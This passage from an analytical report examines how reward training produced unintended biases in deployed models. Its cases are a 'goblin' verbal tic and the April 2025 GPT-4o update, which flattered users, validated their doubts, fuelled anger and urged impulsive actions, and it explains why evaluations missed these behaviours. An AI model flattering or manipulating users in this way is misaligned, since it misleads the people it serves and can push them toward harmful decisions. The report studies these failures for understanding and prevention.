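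The goblin bias also resembles the 52 invented biases in being rewarded only in a limited setting. But a policy can learn a bias from rewards on some prompts and then show it on others. An auditor who tested the reward signals used for ordinary conversations might have found no preference for goblins, yet goblins would still have become more common in those conversations.

Lamparth and colleagues deliberately added a length penalty, but its side effects were much harder to explain than the goblins.

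### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o's sycophancy was also accidental, but it couldn't be measured by counting a single word. OpenAI released an update to the model on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

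In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. According to the longer account, OpenAI optimizes its models against several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how feedback and memory were used, and included fresher data.

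Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal probably added to the sycophancy, because user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

An invented example shows how changing the weights on two reward signals can create a bias toward flattery. Suppose the primary signal gives a flattering answer 1 point less than a frank one, while user ratings give it 2 points more. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.7 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it raises the total by 0.2 points, so optimization now pushes the policy toward flattery even though neither signal has changed. A researcher who tested the two signals separately would get the same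 results before and after.

Like the bonus in CHERRL, the new signal is an extra term in the total score. But unlike removing a bonus for self-praise, removing this signal would lose useful information, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The signal mixes information about quality with a preference for agreement, and Fein and colleagues had trouble separating the two in reward models as well.

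### Why the tests missed it

Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the deployment evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

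The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI uses such tests to compare thumbs ratings, users' preferences between answers, and patterns of use. It had just trained the model on thumbs ratings, so the test partly measured how well the training had worked. In reward-model terms, the proxy used in training and the supposed true reward measured by the test shared a bias. Adding users would have made the results more precise but would not have removed that bias.

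Other evidence suggests that users' approval generally does little to limit sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. Its participants rated sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, supports much of the company's account. Four of them said users in the A/B test preferred the update, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had discussed its sycophancy before the release. In a later review, OpenAI concluded that training had given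 too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

OpenAI had described the restored version, GG, as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was among the updates that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called too sycophantic. The rollback therefore removed a sharp increase in sycophancy but left a lower level in place. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would also have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

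### What company accounts can show

The two cases show that unintended preferences can survive a real pipeline, including the checks meant to stop them. Laboratory studies with small models can't show this. The accounts of these cases are far weaker evidence about how much each cause contributed.

Zhang and colleagues could relate the share of planted pairs to the resulting preference for bold type, but OpenAI hasn't published enough data to do the same for its deployed models. It gives neither the size of the reward for mentioning goblins nor the absolute rate of mentions, so the 175% rise could be from 4 to 11 mentions per million answers or from 4 to 11 per thousand. For GPT-4o, it hasn't published the weights of the reward signals or a measured rate of sycophancy before and after the update.

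Both cases also lack a control. Comparing GPT-5.4's answers with and without the Nerdy prompt shows where the habit appears, but both sets of answers come from a model trained on the Nerdy reward. A control would be the same model trained without that reward. For GPT-4o, it would be the same update without the thumbs signal, and then without each of the other changes. The restored version of GPT-4o can't serve as a control because it differed from the update in several ways and was also sycophantic.

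OpenAI also chose what to publish, and both problems were public before it wrote about them. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that people had found the instruction against mentioning creatures in Codex before the company explained it. Users had complained about GPT-4o's flattery within days. This sample therefore omits biases that nobody noticed or that OpenAI fixed quietly.

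Odd words are more likely to get into that sample than a general shift in tone. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression only weakly tied to what the context calls for, and warns that frequency alone can't identify one. But a reader can notice the word "goblin" in a single answer about tax returns, and a researcher can count it across millions of answers. Kocher and colleagues' search for words that have become more likely would probably find it too. Slightly excessive agreement is harder to spot because no particular word marks it, and each instance can pass for politeness.

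People noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy quickly because the update increased it sharply and the model's most vocal users objected. A slower increase might have looked like an improvement, because people tend to rate sycophantic answers highly. OpenAI's goblin investigation also began with complaints about tone, in this case that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI found a cause for the goblins but offered none for the overfamiliarity.
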